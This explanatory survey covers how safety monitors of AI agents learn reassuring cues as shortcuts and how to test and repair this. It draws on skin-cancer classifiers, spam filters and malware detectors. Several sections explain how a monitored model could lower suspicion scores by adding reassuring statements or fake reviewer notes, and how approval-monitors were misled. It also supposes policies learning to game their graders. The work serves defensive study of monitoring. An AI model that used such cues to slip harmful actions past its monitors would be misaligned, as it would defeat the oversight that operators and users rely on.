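# Reassuring cues that AI monitors mistake for evidence of safety

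## How a sign of trustworthiness becomes a weakness in a monitor

A monitor is a learned system that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity so that an operator can block what looks harmful and allow the rest. The model being monitored is called the policy. Some monitors are guards, text classifiers trained on labelled examples to classify a request or response as safe or unsafe. Others are judges, language models that developers prompt or train to grade or compare outputs. Others are probes, small classifiers that read a policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

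Safe outputs often share features that don't themselves make an output safe. For example, models often apologise when they decline a dangerous request, and careful models often report that they have checked their work. If most of the safe outputs in a monitor's training data contain such a statement and few of the harmful ones do, the monitor can learn to rate any output that contains it as less suspicious. The monitored model can then make a harmful output look safer by adding that statement.

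Companies now use monitors to approve steps that a human used to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in this mode by default. In the company's coding study of 1,053 paid testers, each session included one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. So a flawed monitor can outperform an inattentive human, but the question remains what its flaws are and whether the agent it monitors can exploit them.

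### From a score to a decision

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, set out the usual arrangement. The monitor reads the user's task and a record of the agent's actions and returns a suspicion score; the higher the score, the stronger the case for sending the record to a human. The operator chooses a false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor may flag. Running the monitor on known harmless records shows which score only that share of them exceeds, and this score becomes the threshold. From then on the monitor flags whatever scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the aim is the highest recall that the chosen false positive rate allows. (For a grader of answers, "false positive rate" usually means the share of wrong answers that it accepts.)

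In *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, Ferrao and Kumar (2026) built monitors that score a transcript in a single pass through a language model. The model reads the whole transcript and produces two numbers, z₁ for "harmful" and z₀ for "benign", and the score is 1/(1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀)). The difference z₁ − z₀ is the logarithm of the odds of harm. Any phrase in the transcript can raise or lower this difference, and nothing in the formula prevents a reassuring sentence in one place from offsetting a dangerous command in another.

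Operators keep the false positive rate low because, as Ferrao and Kumar point out, each false alarm blocks a harmless action, and a run of them halts the agent until the user responds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that lowering this rate can mean missing more harm. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. Adding a slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so it represents about nine missed actions.

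A false positive rate that looks low for a single check can also be high for a whole task. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if a monitor flags 5% of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, 40% of harmless ten-step tasks will set off at least one alarm. Stricter thresholds also need more data. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence needs at least 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% false positive rate and at least 299 for a 1% rate.

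Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors but poor at revealing the effect of a cue. If 5% of the harmful items in a test set carry a phrase that sends them to the bottom of the ranking, AUROC falls by at most 0.05, so a monitor that started at 0.98 still scores at least 0.93, which looks excellent. If the phrase instead lowers every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change because the ranking stays the same, but harmful items that were just above the threshold fall below it.

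Gao and Karne both observed such gaps. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction an attacker had planted in its input. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.922, but at a threshold fixed beforehand for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which at least one of ten attempts went wrong. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests to vary their bluntness but not their intent. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. WildGuard, one of the guards, flagged 99% of the blunt versions but only 54% of the indirect ones, while its AUROC slipped from 1.00 to 0.96.

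Better summaries focus on low false positive rates. Ferrao and Kumar use only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 20%. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) uses logAUC for its stronger classifiers. This measure covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the strictest thresholds more weight. But neither measure can show the effect of a cue that is absent from the harmful items in the test set.

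### Shortcuts

The underlying fault is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance drops to guessing when the shapes move to other positions, because it had learned their location and ignored their shape.

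These two rules both give the right answer on a test set drawn from the same source as the training set, so only data that differ systematically can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not solve the problem, because they still contain the biases that create shortcuts.

Here, a shortcut is a feature, rather than a rule, that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the label describes. A reassuring cue is a shortcut that lowers a monitor's suspicion score and that someone can add without changing the content under review.

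Text classifiers readily learn such features. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) mention film review classifiers for which the words "7 out of 10" are enough to produce a positive verdict, even when the rest of the review is negative. They also planted a shortcut by inserting two invented words into part of a review dataset and having the order of those words determine the label, regardless of the review's content. A model trained on this data scored 100% on a test set in which every review contained the two words, while a model not trained on it scored at chance.

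Martin and Roger saw a related problem in monitors themselves. They trained a language model to recognise requests for harmful help, then gave it similar transcripts and asked instead whether the user was French. The model still answered yes when the transcript contained a harmful request, although it had answered the question about nationality correctly before the training. A test that used only the original question would not have revealed this problem.

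### A worked example

A developer might train a monitor on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful outputs, where a cue, such as a statement that the work has passed a check, appears in 800 of the safe ones and 100 of the harmful ones. The monitor then evaluates a new output whose other evidence puts the odds of harm at 4 to 1. If the cue is unrelated to that other evidence within each group, then by Bayes' rule the monitor should multiply those odds by the frequency of the cue's presence (or absence) among harmful outputs divided by its frequency among safe ones.

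| Situation | Factor for the cue | Odds of harm | Probability of harm | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 18 to 1 | 0.95 | flag |
| Cue present | 0.10 / 0.80 = 1/8 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | pass |
| Policy adds the cue to everything (correct answer) | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | flag |

The first two rows show what the monitor reports, and they are correct on the training data, where only a third of outputs like these that carry the cue are harmful. The third row shows what the monitor should report once the policy adds the cue to every output, because a feature that every output has cannot separate the safe from the harmful. The monitor cannot detect this change, so it still multiplies the odds by one eighth, reports 0.33, and passes an output that is harmful four times out of five.

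Adding the cue divides the monitor's estimated odds of harm by 36. With the cue, an output passes unless the other evidence puts the odds of harm above 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. The monitor can still rank outputs correctly. Suppose the other evidence favors harm by 4 to 1 for a harmful output and favors safety by 4 to 1 for a harmless one. If both contain the cue, the harmful output scores 0.33 and the harmless one 0.03. AUROC counts this pair as a success because the harmful output scores higher, even though both outputs pass.

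Ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness either. A monitor that looked only at the cue would be right on 1,700 of the 2,000 training outputs, or 85%, and about as often on fresh outputs from the same source. It would catch 90% of the harmful ones. A developer who hid the cue from the monitor would probably see accuracy fall and might well restore it. Once the policy starts adding the cue to every output, the cue-only monitor's recall falls from 90% to zero, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Relying on the cue was correct for the training data and became a mistake only when the policy's behaviour changed, so the developer could not have detected the problem from any score on earlier data.

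New labels would correct the error, but the usual review process makes them hard to get. In the scheme that Ben-Levi and colleagues describe, a human sees a record only if its score exceeds the threshold. If the cue lowers a record's score below the threshold, nobody reviews that record unless the operator also samples records that the monitor passes.

### Reliance, cost and use

The example conflates three claims that need separate evidence: that the monitor relies on the cue, that the policy could easily add the cue, and that the policy does add it.

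A feature can correlate with a label in the training data without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched a large collection of sentence pairs for surface features that predict whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards the other. The word "never", for instance, is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86, compared with 36 for the imaginary cue above. They then removed the features from individual examples without changing the meaning, and measured whether the prediction changed. Of ten suspect features, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. In a sentiment task, the same procedure found none that the model used. An audit of the training data can therefore identify features a monitor might rely on, but not which ones it does rely on, and these can differ between two monitors trained on the same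 data.

Cost depends on who writes the text that the monitor reads. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray. That is a shortcut, but patients do not choose their tokens. A language model, by contrast, can add a sentence to almost anything it writes. An operator can raise the cost by narrowing what the monitor sees, and Anthropic does so in Claude Code: it removes the agent's own messages, so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into approval, along with the output of its tools. The monitor reads the user's messages and the bare commands. (A monotone score, one that can never fall when content is added, would take the benefit out of additions altogether.)

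The monitor still relied on reassurance when it could not see the agent's prose. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but then accepted what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence". For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the monitor took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The agent cannot forge such a message through its own commentary, but the monitor will still make this mistake when a user's request is vague enough to pass for approval.

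A policy can learn to add reassuring cues without any plan to do so, since training that rewards a grader's approval can favour whatever raises the grade. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at OpenAI that approves or denies requests by the coding agent Codex to act outside its restricted environment. Human and automated testers found cases in which this monitor could be misled into approving a command. These cases are evidence about whether the monitor can be misled and how difficult that is, but not about whether Codex tries to mislead it. For that, OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer. It also stops a session after repeated denials, which limits how far an agent can get by trying one justification after another.

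### The insertion test

Reliance is the easiest of the three claims to test directly. An insertion test scores the same item with and without an added cue, changing nothing else, so any systematic difference in the score is due to the addition. In practice, the most important result is how many harmful items the monitor correctly flagged without the cue but scores below the threshold with it. A tester should therefore use the deployment threshold and report this number along with the average change in score.

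In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) test judges for a property they call cue invariance. A judge has this property if changing the cues, but not the evidence, alters neither its verdicts nor its explanations. They showed judges the same pairs of summaries with no label, with true labels of origin, with the labels reversed, and with an official-looking badge that carried no information. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a related design for judges that compare two answers. It gives each answer each label in turn, in sentences with identical wording and punctuation, so that a preference for one of the answers isn't mistaken for a preference for its label.

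Language models also vary from run to run, so a test has to separate that variation from the cue's effect. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had each item judged three times without the cue and three times with it, and took the majority verdict in each condition. The judges had tools for inspecting an agent's finished work, and the cue was a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. Not all of this effect came from reassurance, because the note sometimes said that good work had failed, and on four of the five datasets this version did more damage than the one vouching for bad work. The note also swayed the judge about half as much when it appeared inside the agent's own transcript, which is where a policy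 would have to put it.

Inserting a cue also makes the item longer, moves the harmful part and gives the monitor more harmless text to read, and any of these changes could lower the score. The control for them is neutral text of the same length, in the same place and format, that makes no claim about safety or quality. Brown and colleagues used this control in a further experiment with a single judge. A note that named a reviewer but asserted nothing had about the same effect as the neutral text, while notes that asserted a verdict moved the judge much further, so most of the effect came from the assertion.

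Suppose adding a reassuring cue to 100 correctly flagged items moves 30 of them below the flagging threshold, while adding neutral text of the same length moves 12. The cue itself accounts for 18 of the 30. The other 12 come from a separate fault, which training the monitor to ignore the cue would not fix.

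## Skin-cancer classifiers that read coloured patches as a sign of health

Dermatologists photograph moles and other skin lesions through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens held against the skin. Many researchers train skin-cancer classifiers on a large archive of these photographs and their diagnoses, published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Some of the photographs show a coloured oval patch beside the lesion. The patch is a chart for calibrating colour and has nothing to do with whether the lesion is cancerous. But in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

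A classifier that flags malignant lesions and passes benign ones works as a monitor, and the coloured patch is a reassuring cue for it. The case provides a measurement of the classifier's reliance on the patches in both directions and a long record of attempts to fix it. It provides no evidence about exploitation, because nobody placed the patches to deceive the classifier.

Nauta and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the images and tested on the rest. They used VGG16, a standard image classifier already trained on everyday photographs. They froze the layers that extract visual features and retrained only the final layers, which turn those features into a probability that the lesion is malignant. They counted a lesion as malignant if this probability exceeded 0.4, a threshold they chose to catch more cancers. On the full test set, the classifier had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.902 and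 a specificity (the share of benign images classified as benign) of 0.750.

### Adding patches and removing them

No photograph in this data shows a cancer next to a patch, so for an insertion test Nauta and colleagues had to make some, by cutting patches out of benign images and pasting them into malignant ones. They discarded by hand the images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 of 492. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. The classifier had caught about 320 of these cancers, and with the patch added it missed about 250 of them. (Nauta and colleagues describe the loss as 69.5% of the cancers first classified correctly, but that is the share of all 361 images. Of the cancers first caught, the classifier lost 78%.)

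A pasted patch also hides some skin, which could itself have caused the large drops. When the same areas were filled with artificial skin instead, the large drops did not occur.

For the opposite test, they used inpainting, in which a generative network fills a masked part of an image with plausible pixels. They trained this network only on images without patches, so that it would learn to generate skin. They also enlarged the masks slightly, because a leftover coloured rim could lead the network to restore the patch. After inpainting, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of the benign images that had contained a patch, by 0.27 on average, and specificity on these images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The inpainting itself probably did not cause the rise, because when they filled random ovals in patch-free images, most predictions hardly changed, and the larger changes tended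 to be towards benign.

Inserting patches into images of cancers gives an estimate of how many the classifier would miss if clinics began to photograph cancers with patches, a danger that no existing score includes. Removing patches from benign images shows how much of the existing score depended on them. Specificity was 0.999 on benign images with patches and 0.537 on those without, a gap of 46 points. Painting out the patches lowered the first figure to 0.788, so they account for about 21 points of the gap. The other 25 probably arise because the lesions photographed with patches are easier to classify, since Nauta and colleagues suspect that patches occur more often beside plainly benign lesions. Painting out every patch would lower specificity on the full test set from 0.750 to about 0.65.

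Testing only the removal of patches would have made the fault look mild, because the classifier still classified nearly four in five of the altered benign images as benign. It can often do without the patch in a benign image because the other evidence agrees with it, but in a malignant image the patch conflicts with that evidence and usually outweighs it.

*Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) tested statistically whether predictions depend on a given feature, and found that other ISIC classifiers also used the patches, along with the patient's age and skin colour.

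### Cleaning or balancing the training data

The simplest repair for a known cue is to remove it from the training data. Nauta and colleagues painted over every patch in the training set and retrained the classifier. It did about as well as before on the full test set, with a sensitivity of 0.868 and a specificity of 0.775. But inserting patches into malignant images still cut sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. A test that only painted out patches would have missed this problem, because doing so now lowered specificity on those images only from 0.999 to 0.993.

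The retrained classifier could not have learned that patches mean health, because its training data contained none. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were so unlike the cleaned data that its output became unreliable. The classifier's frozen feature layers, which came from training on everyday photographs, may also have contributed. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes an experiment that gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images. Networks trained on patch-free skin images ignored the patches, while networks with weights from everyday photographs reacted more strongly. With only ten images, this is only weak evidence that the frozen layers played a part.

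Discarding the affected images has also left much of the problem in place. In *S²COPE* (2026), a filter removed 83% of the images with patches before a skin-lesion probe was retrained. An inserted patch turned 74.9% of correctly classified cancers into misses before the retraining and 59.9% afterwards. By the same measure, Nauta and colleagues' retraining reduced the figure from 78% to 39%.

To teach a model to ignore a cue, the training data should contain the cue with both labels, because deleting the cue doesn't teach this. A developer of a text monitor might likewise balance a phrase across safe and harmful examples. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) tried this with dark corners, the black rim that a dermoscope's round lens can leave around an image. Dark corners are more common in melanoma images, so they raise suspicion rather than lower it. The researchers trained one network on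 clean images and two on images to which they had added artificial dark corners, then tested all three on 4,124 images with real dark corners. The networks trained with dark corners did better, mainly because they flagged fewer harmless lesions.

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) applied the same principle to the skin around the lesion. The method uses the classifier's explanations to locate the lesion, leaves it unchanged and repaints the rest of the image in a range of skin tones. This reduced background-driven errors nearly fourfold without lowering accuracy. The benefit came from breaking the link between background and diagnosis. The choice of skin tones mattered little, but flat fills without texture eliminated the benefit.

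### Penalising the classifier for using the patch

A developer can also leave the patches in the data and change the training objective. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, split the network's output into β, the contribution of a chosen region, and γ, the contribution of everything else. For each image with a patch, training then minimises

prediction error + λ · |β(patch) − 0|

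where zero is the importance the patch ought to have and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They located the patches automatically, as segments whose colour differed from that of typical skin.

On test images without patches, the penalty raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89, and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.61. But a network trained without any of the patched images reached 0.88 and 0.59, so discarding those images gave much of the gain. An older penalty, which acts on the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels, lowered AUROC to 0.75, though memory limits prevented Rieger and colleagues from tuning it fully. The comparison omits the most important test, malignant images with inserted patches, so it can't show whether the penalised network would still miss a cancer beside a patch.

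Such a penalty may also improve the explanation but leave the decision much as it was. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested for this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), using pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on explanations raised the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best when a mask could cut the shortcut away, and less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

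Other penalties target a network's ability to recognise the cue at all. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers of kidney lesions, where the suspected shortcut was the stain that laboratories apply to tissue. The 9,674 images came from three hospitals and covered four stains. The network had one output for the lesion and another for the stain. Its loss was the lesion error plus μ times the stain error, so a positive μ rewards the network for recognising the stain and a negative μ penalises it. If the network relies on the stain, its lesion accuracy should change as μ changes. The study adapted this test from *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

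Lesion accuracy did not measurably change, which gave no sign of a shortcut, even though a separate network could identify the stain almost perfectly. The adversarial penalty (a strongly negative μ) was harmful, raising a measure of uncertainty in the lesion predictions from about 0.06 to about 0.5. It also pushed the accuracy of stain predictions below chance. A network can be wrong more often than chance only if it still has information about the stain, so the penalty had not removed that information.

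Daouk and colleagues then replaced the penalty with an entropy term, which rewards the network for spreading its stain predictions evenly over the four stains. Stain predictions stayed at chance, and lesion accuracy and uncertainty did not change. This shows that the entropy term did no harm, but it doesn't show that the term can repair a shortcut, because there was none to repair. Chance-level stain predictions also don't prove that the network's features had lost information about the stain. The stain output was also at chance when μ was zero, because nothing had trained it.

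### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare combination of label and cue hardly counts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead sorted the training examples into groups, one for each combination, and chose the network's parameters θ to minimise the highest average loss in any group:

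min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, the sum runs over those examples, and ℓ is the loss on an input x with label y. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

Suppose a skin dataset has 10,000 images, of which only 50 show a cancer beside a coloured patch. Classifier A relies on the patches, while classifier B mostly ignores them.

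| Group | Images | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 4,000 | 0 (0%) | 240 (6%) |
| Benign, no patch | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 550 (11%) |
| Malignant, no patch | 950 | 95 (10%) | 114 (12%) |
| Malignant, patch | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
| All images | 10,000 | 635 (6.4%) | 914 (9.1%) |

If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training selects model A because it makes fewer errors overall. Group-robust training selects model B because its error rate in its worst group is 20%, compared with 80% for A. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, which is 20% for A and 80% for B.

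Sagawa and colleagues tested group-robust training on Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights raised it to 84.6%, with an average accuracy of 96.6%.

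That extra penalty matters because a large network can memorise the few rare examples. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the group-robust objective has nothing to correct. On a set of celebrity faces, group-robust training alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. With early stopping, it reached 88.3%. On sentence pairs, where "never" can again serve as a shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group-robust training, both stopped early.

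Group-robust training needs examples in every group, but the data Nauta and colleagues used has no malignant images with patches. A developer would first have to create some, for instance by inserting patches into malignant images.

Scarce data make the results of repairs erratic, even when no group is empty. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs on nine versions of five datasets, most with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. They applied each repair to a network that had already learned the shortcut. Group-robust training improved worst-group accuracy on eight of the nine versions, but the gains varied widely. Accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% on tissue slides whose colour revealed the hospital, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% on photographs where gender predicted hair colour.

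The most consistent repair in the comparison generates altered images that change the classifier's verdict, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data under its old label. The method achieved the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine versions, and earlier work showed that it can help even when a group has no training examples. But the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data as a stand-in for a human expert, and few developers have such a network. On one version of the tissue slides, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

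Most of these methods also need someone to mark which examples contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this by clustering the classifier's explanations, but got usable marks for only five of the nine versions. Even methods that train without group labels may still rely on group information to select the final model, as every method did in the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). That selection can be unreliable when the rare groups are small. Most of Delzer and Bender's validation sets had two images in each rare group, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 50 points.

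### Cues that nobody has named

These repairs all depend on someone having noticed the cue, or at least the kind of region where it appears. Bissoto (2022), in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, found that skin classifiers corrected for a known set of artefacts improved only on test sets with similar artefacts. On other data, the corrected classifiers did not learn to favour clinically meaningful features.

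Developers often use explanation methods to look for the remaining cues. Researchers can test these methods by planting a shortcut, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To measure reliance, they added the shortcut to images that the model had not assigned to the associated class. They called a model reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to that class, and clean if fewer than 10% did.

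They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps of important pixels, scores for user-defined concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. Heat maps and concept scores could confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when the tester knew about the signal and examined the right images. Both were less reliable for the blur, even under those conditions. When the tester did not know about the signal and examined only images without it, none of the methods gave a conclusive warning. Heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it.

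In a study with similar results, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave the classifier that relied on one a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been told about shortcuts, only those shown concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

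*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods can reveal unknown shortcuts when a tester compares models that rely on them with clean models. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues are consistent with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of their four heat-map methods gave different explanations for the two kinds of model, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But a developer who audits a single model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

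For text, how well a shortcut can be found depends heavily on the method. Filippova and Ebert used four methods to look for their planted pair of words, and precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted, ranged from 0.31 to 1.00. Single-word shortcuts were easy to find, but a method that worked for one model could fail for another. A developer can therefore plant a shortcut in a copy of the monitor and test whether the chosen method finds it before trusting that method on the real monitor.

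More recent tests vary the strength of the shortcut. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added a microscope-lens artefact to a growing share of one diagnostic class in ISIC images and checked whether the audit's results tracked the model's growing reliance on the artefact. It also ran the audit on a clean model, using test images in which the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, to check whether the audit mistakes a correlation in the data for reliance by the model.

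An explanation method that isn't fully reliable can still be useful if it only proposes candidates for a direct test, because a false alarm then leads to just one extra test. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) used this approach on a classifier that detects cars in street scenes, treating its internal workings as hidden. They trained a second network that scores small image regions separately and adds up the evidence, to see which regions counted towards "car". They picked out those that contained no car, such as bins and kerbs, copied them to other positions in the same images and ran the original classifier on the results. The copied regions significantly influenced its predictions. The method needs only the original classifier's training data and outputs.

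The coloured patches can be found in a similar way. The method in *S²COPE* generated concepts such as "green circular patch" from the ISIC images without any information about the patches, but its filtering step then used patch labels to choose which concepts to act on.

Some cues cannot be cut out of an image because they have no clear outline. *From What to How* (2025) broke down a melanoma classifier's internal representation into components and found one that responded to red colouring, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. Altering the red colouring in test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The repair was to retrain the classifier with random variation added along this component. Afterwards, the classifier treated the component as weak evidence for melanoma, which could be medically valid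 if the redness is in the lesion itself.

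## Spam and malware filters that added harmless content could outvote

Spammers added harmless words to their messages to get them past filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked. They trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail. By adding 150 words or fewer to each message, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam through without testing any messages on the filter. A spammer who could test messages needed only 30 words.

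The added words worked because the filters associated them with legitimate mail, not because they made the messages longer. Random dictionary words provide a rough control. They made a message look more like spam on average, probably because much spam already contained them.

Both filters add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In the simpler one, a naive Bayes filter, the total is

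log odds of spam = log (P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log (P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam adds a negative term. The terms are logarithms, so a cue that multiplied the odds of harm by 1/8 in the earlier worked example would add about −2.1 here. A sender can add any number of negative terms, and enough of them will outweigh any evidence of spam.

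The more accurate filter let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter at the same false positive rate, but it also had stronger reassuring cues. Its most reassuring word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. The stronger cues didn't always help spammers, who still had to find those words, and without test messages they could defeat naive Bayes somewhat more easily.

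Lowd and Meek proposed retraining the filter often and giving recent messages extra weight, which worked well in preliminary tests. Retraining suits email because recipients see the spam that gets through and can label it, whereas the operator of an AI monitor often lacks such labels.

### Sums and maxima

Another response is to change how the filter combines evidence. Suppose a monitor scores each line of a record and flags the record if the combined score exceeds 1. One line is strong evidence of harm and scores +3, while ordinary lines score −0.5 each. If the monitor adds the scores, five ordinary lines lower the total to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the record passes. If it uses the highest score instead, the result stays at 3 however many ordinary lines the record contains, and the monitor flags it.

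Researchers call this step pooling, and designers of activation probes face the same choice when they combine scores across a text. Averaging is no safer than adding, because even lines that score exactly zero would dilute the evidence. In this example, the average falls to about 0.08.

Malware detectors have the same weakness as spam filters. Many of them examine a program without running it and list features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker can add harmless code to a malicious program without changing what it does. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (*More Is Never Less*, 2026) point out that an ordinary neural network begins by adding up a set of learned numbers for each feature, so it pools by summing even if its designers never chose to. To confirm this, they rewrote a trained malware detector called DeepDrebin to make the sum explicit, and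 it produced exactly the same results.

They distinguish two ways in which added features defeat such a network. Its first layer produces a few hundred intermediate values, called channels, some of which push the final score towards "malware" and others towards "benign". Cancellation happens when harmless features reduce the value of a malware channel by contributing negative amounts to it, as in the sum above. Accumulation happens when the malware channel keeps its value but harmless features build up in a benign channel. For instance, if the malware channel holds 3 and each of five added features puts 0.5 into a benign channel that the network subtracts, the score again falls to 0.5.

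Taking the maximum within each channel prevents cancellation, because an added feature can't lower the largest value already there. It also limits accumulation, so in the example the benign channel would stay at 0.5 no matter how many such features the attacker added, and the score would be 2.5. But a single feature that puts 2.5 into the benign channel would still lower the score to 0.5.

Herzog and colleagues observed both effects in Android malware. Attacks on DeepDrebin reduced the share of active malware channels from 28% to 13%. In a network that took maxima, attacks left the malware channels unchanged but raised the share of active benign channels from 63% to 71%. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the network, still got 96.5% of previously detected malware through.

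Their detector, MalSets, therefore also constrains the last step. It converts each feature into 200 channel values independently of the other features, keeps the largest value in each channel, and adds up these maximums using weights that cannot be negative. Adding a feature doesn't change the existing features' values, so the maximums can't fall, and the score is therefore monotone. None of the five attacks they tried got any detected malware past it, even with up to 100 pieces of harmless code added to each app.

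### What a monotone score guarantees

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state the guarantee in a general form. They start from the set of changes an attacker can make, and write P ≤ P′ if some sequence of those changes turns program P into program P′. The detector extracts features φ(P), computes a score f(φ(P)) and flags the program if the score is at least τ. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

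f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

Under this definition, no allowed change can turn a flagged program into one that passes. The definition limits the kind of change but not the amount. Most earlier guarantees, which come from image recognition, assume the attacker can make only small changes, because a picture must still look right to a person. A malware author can add as much useless code as they like, since nobody looks at it.

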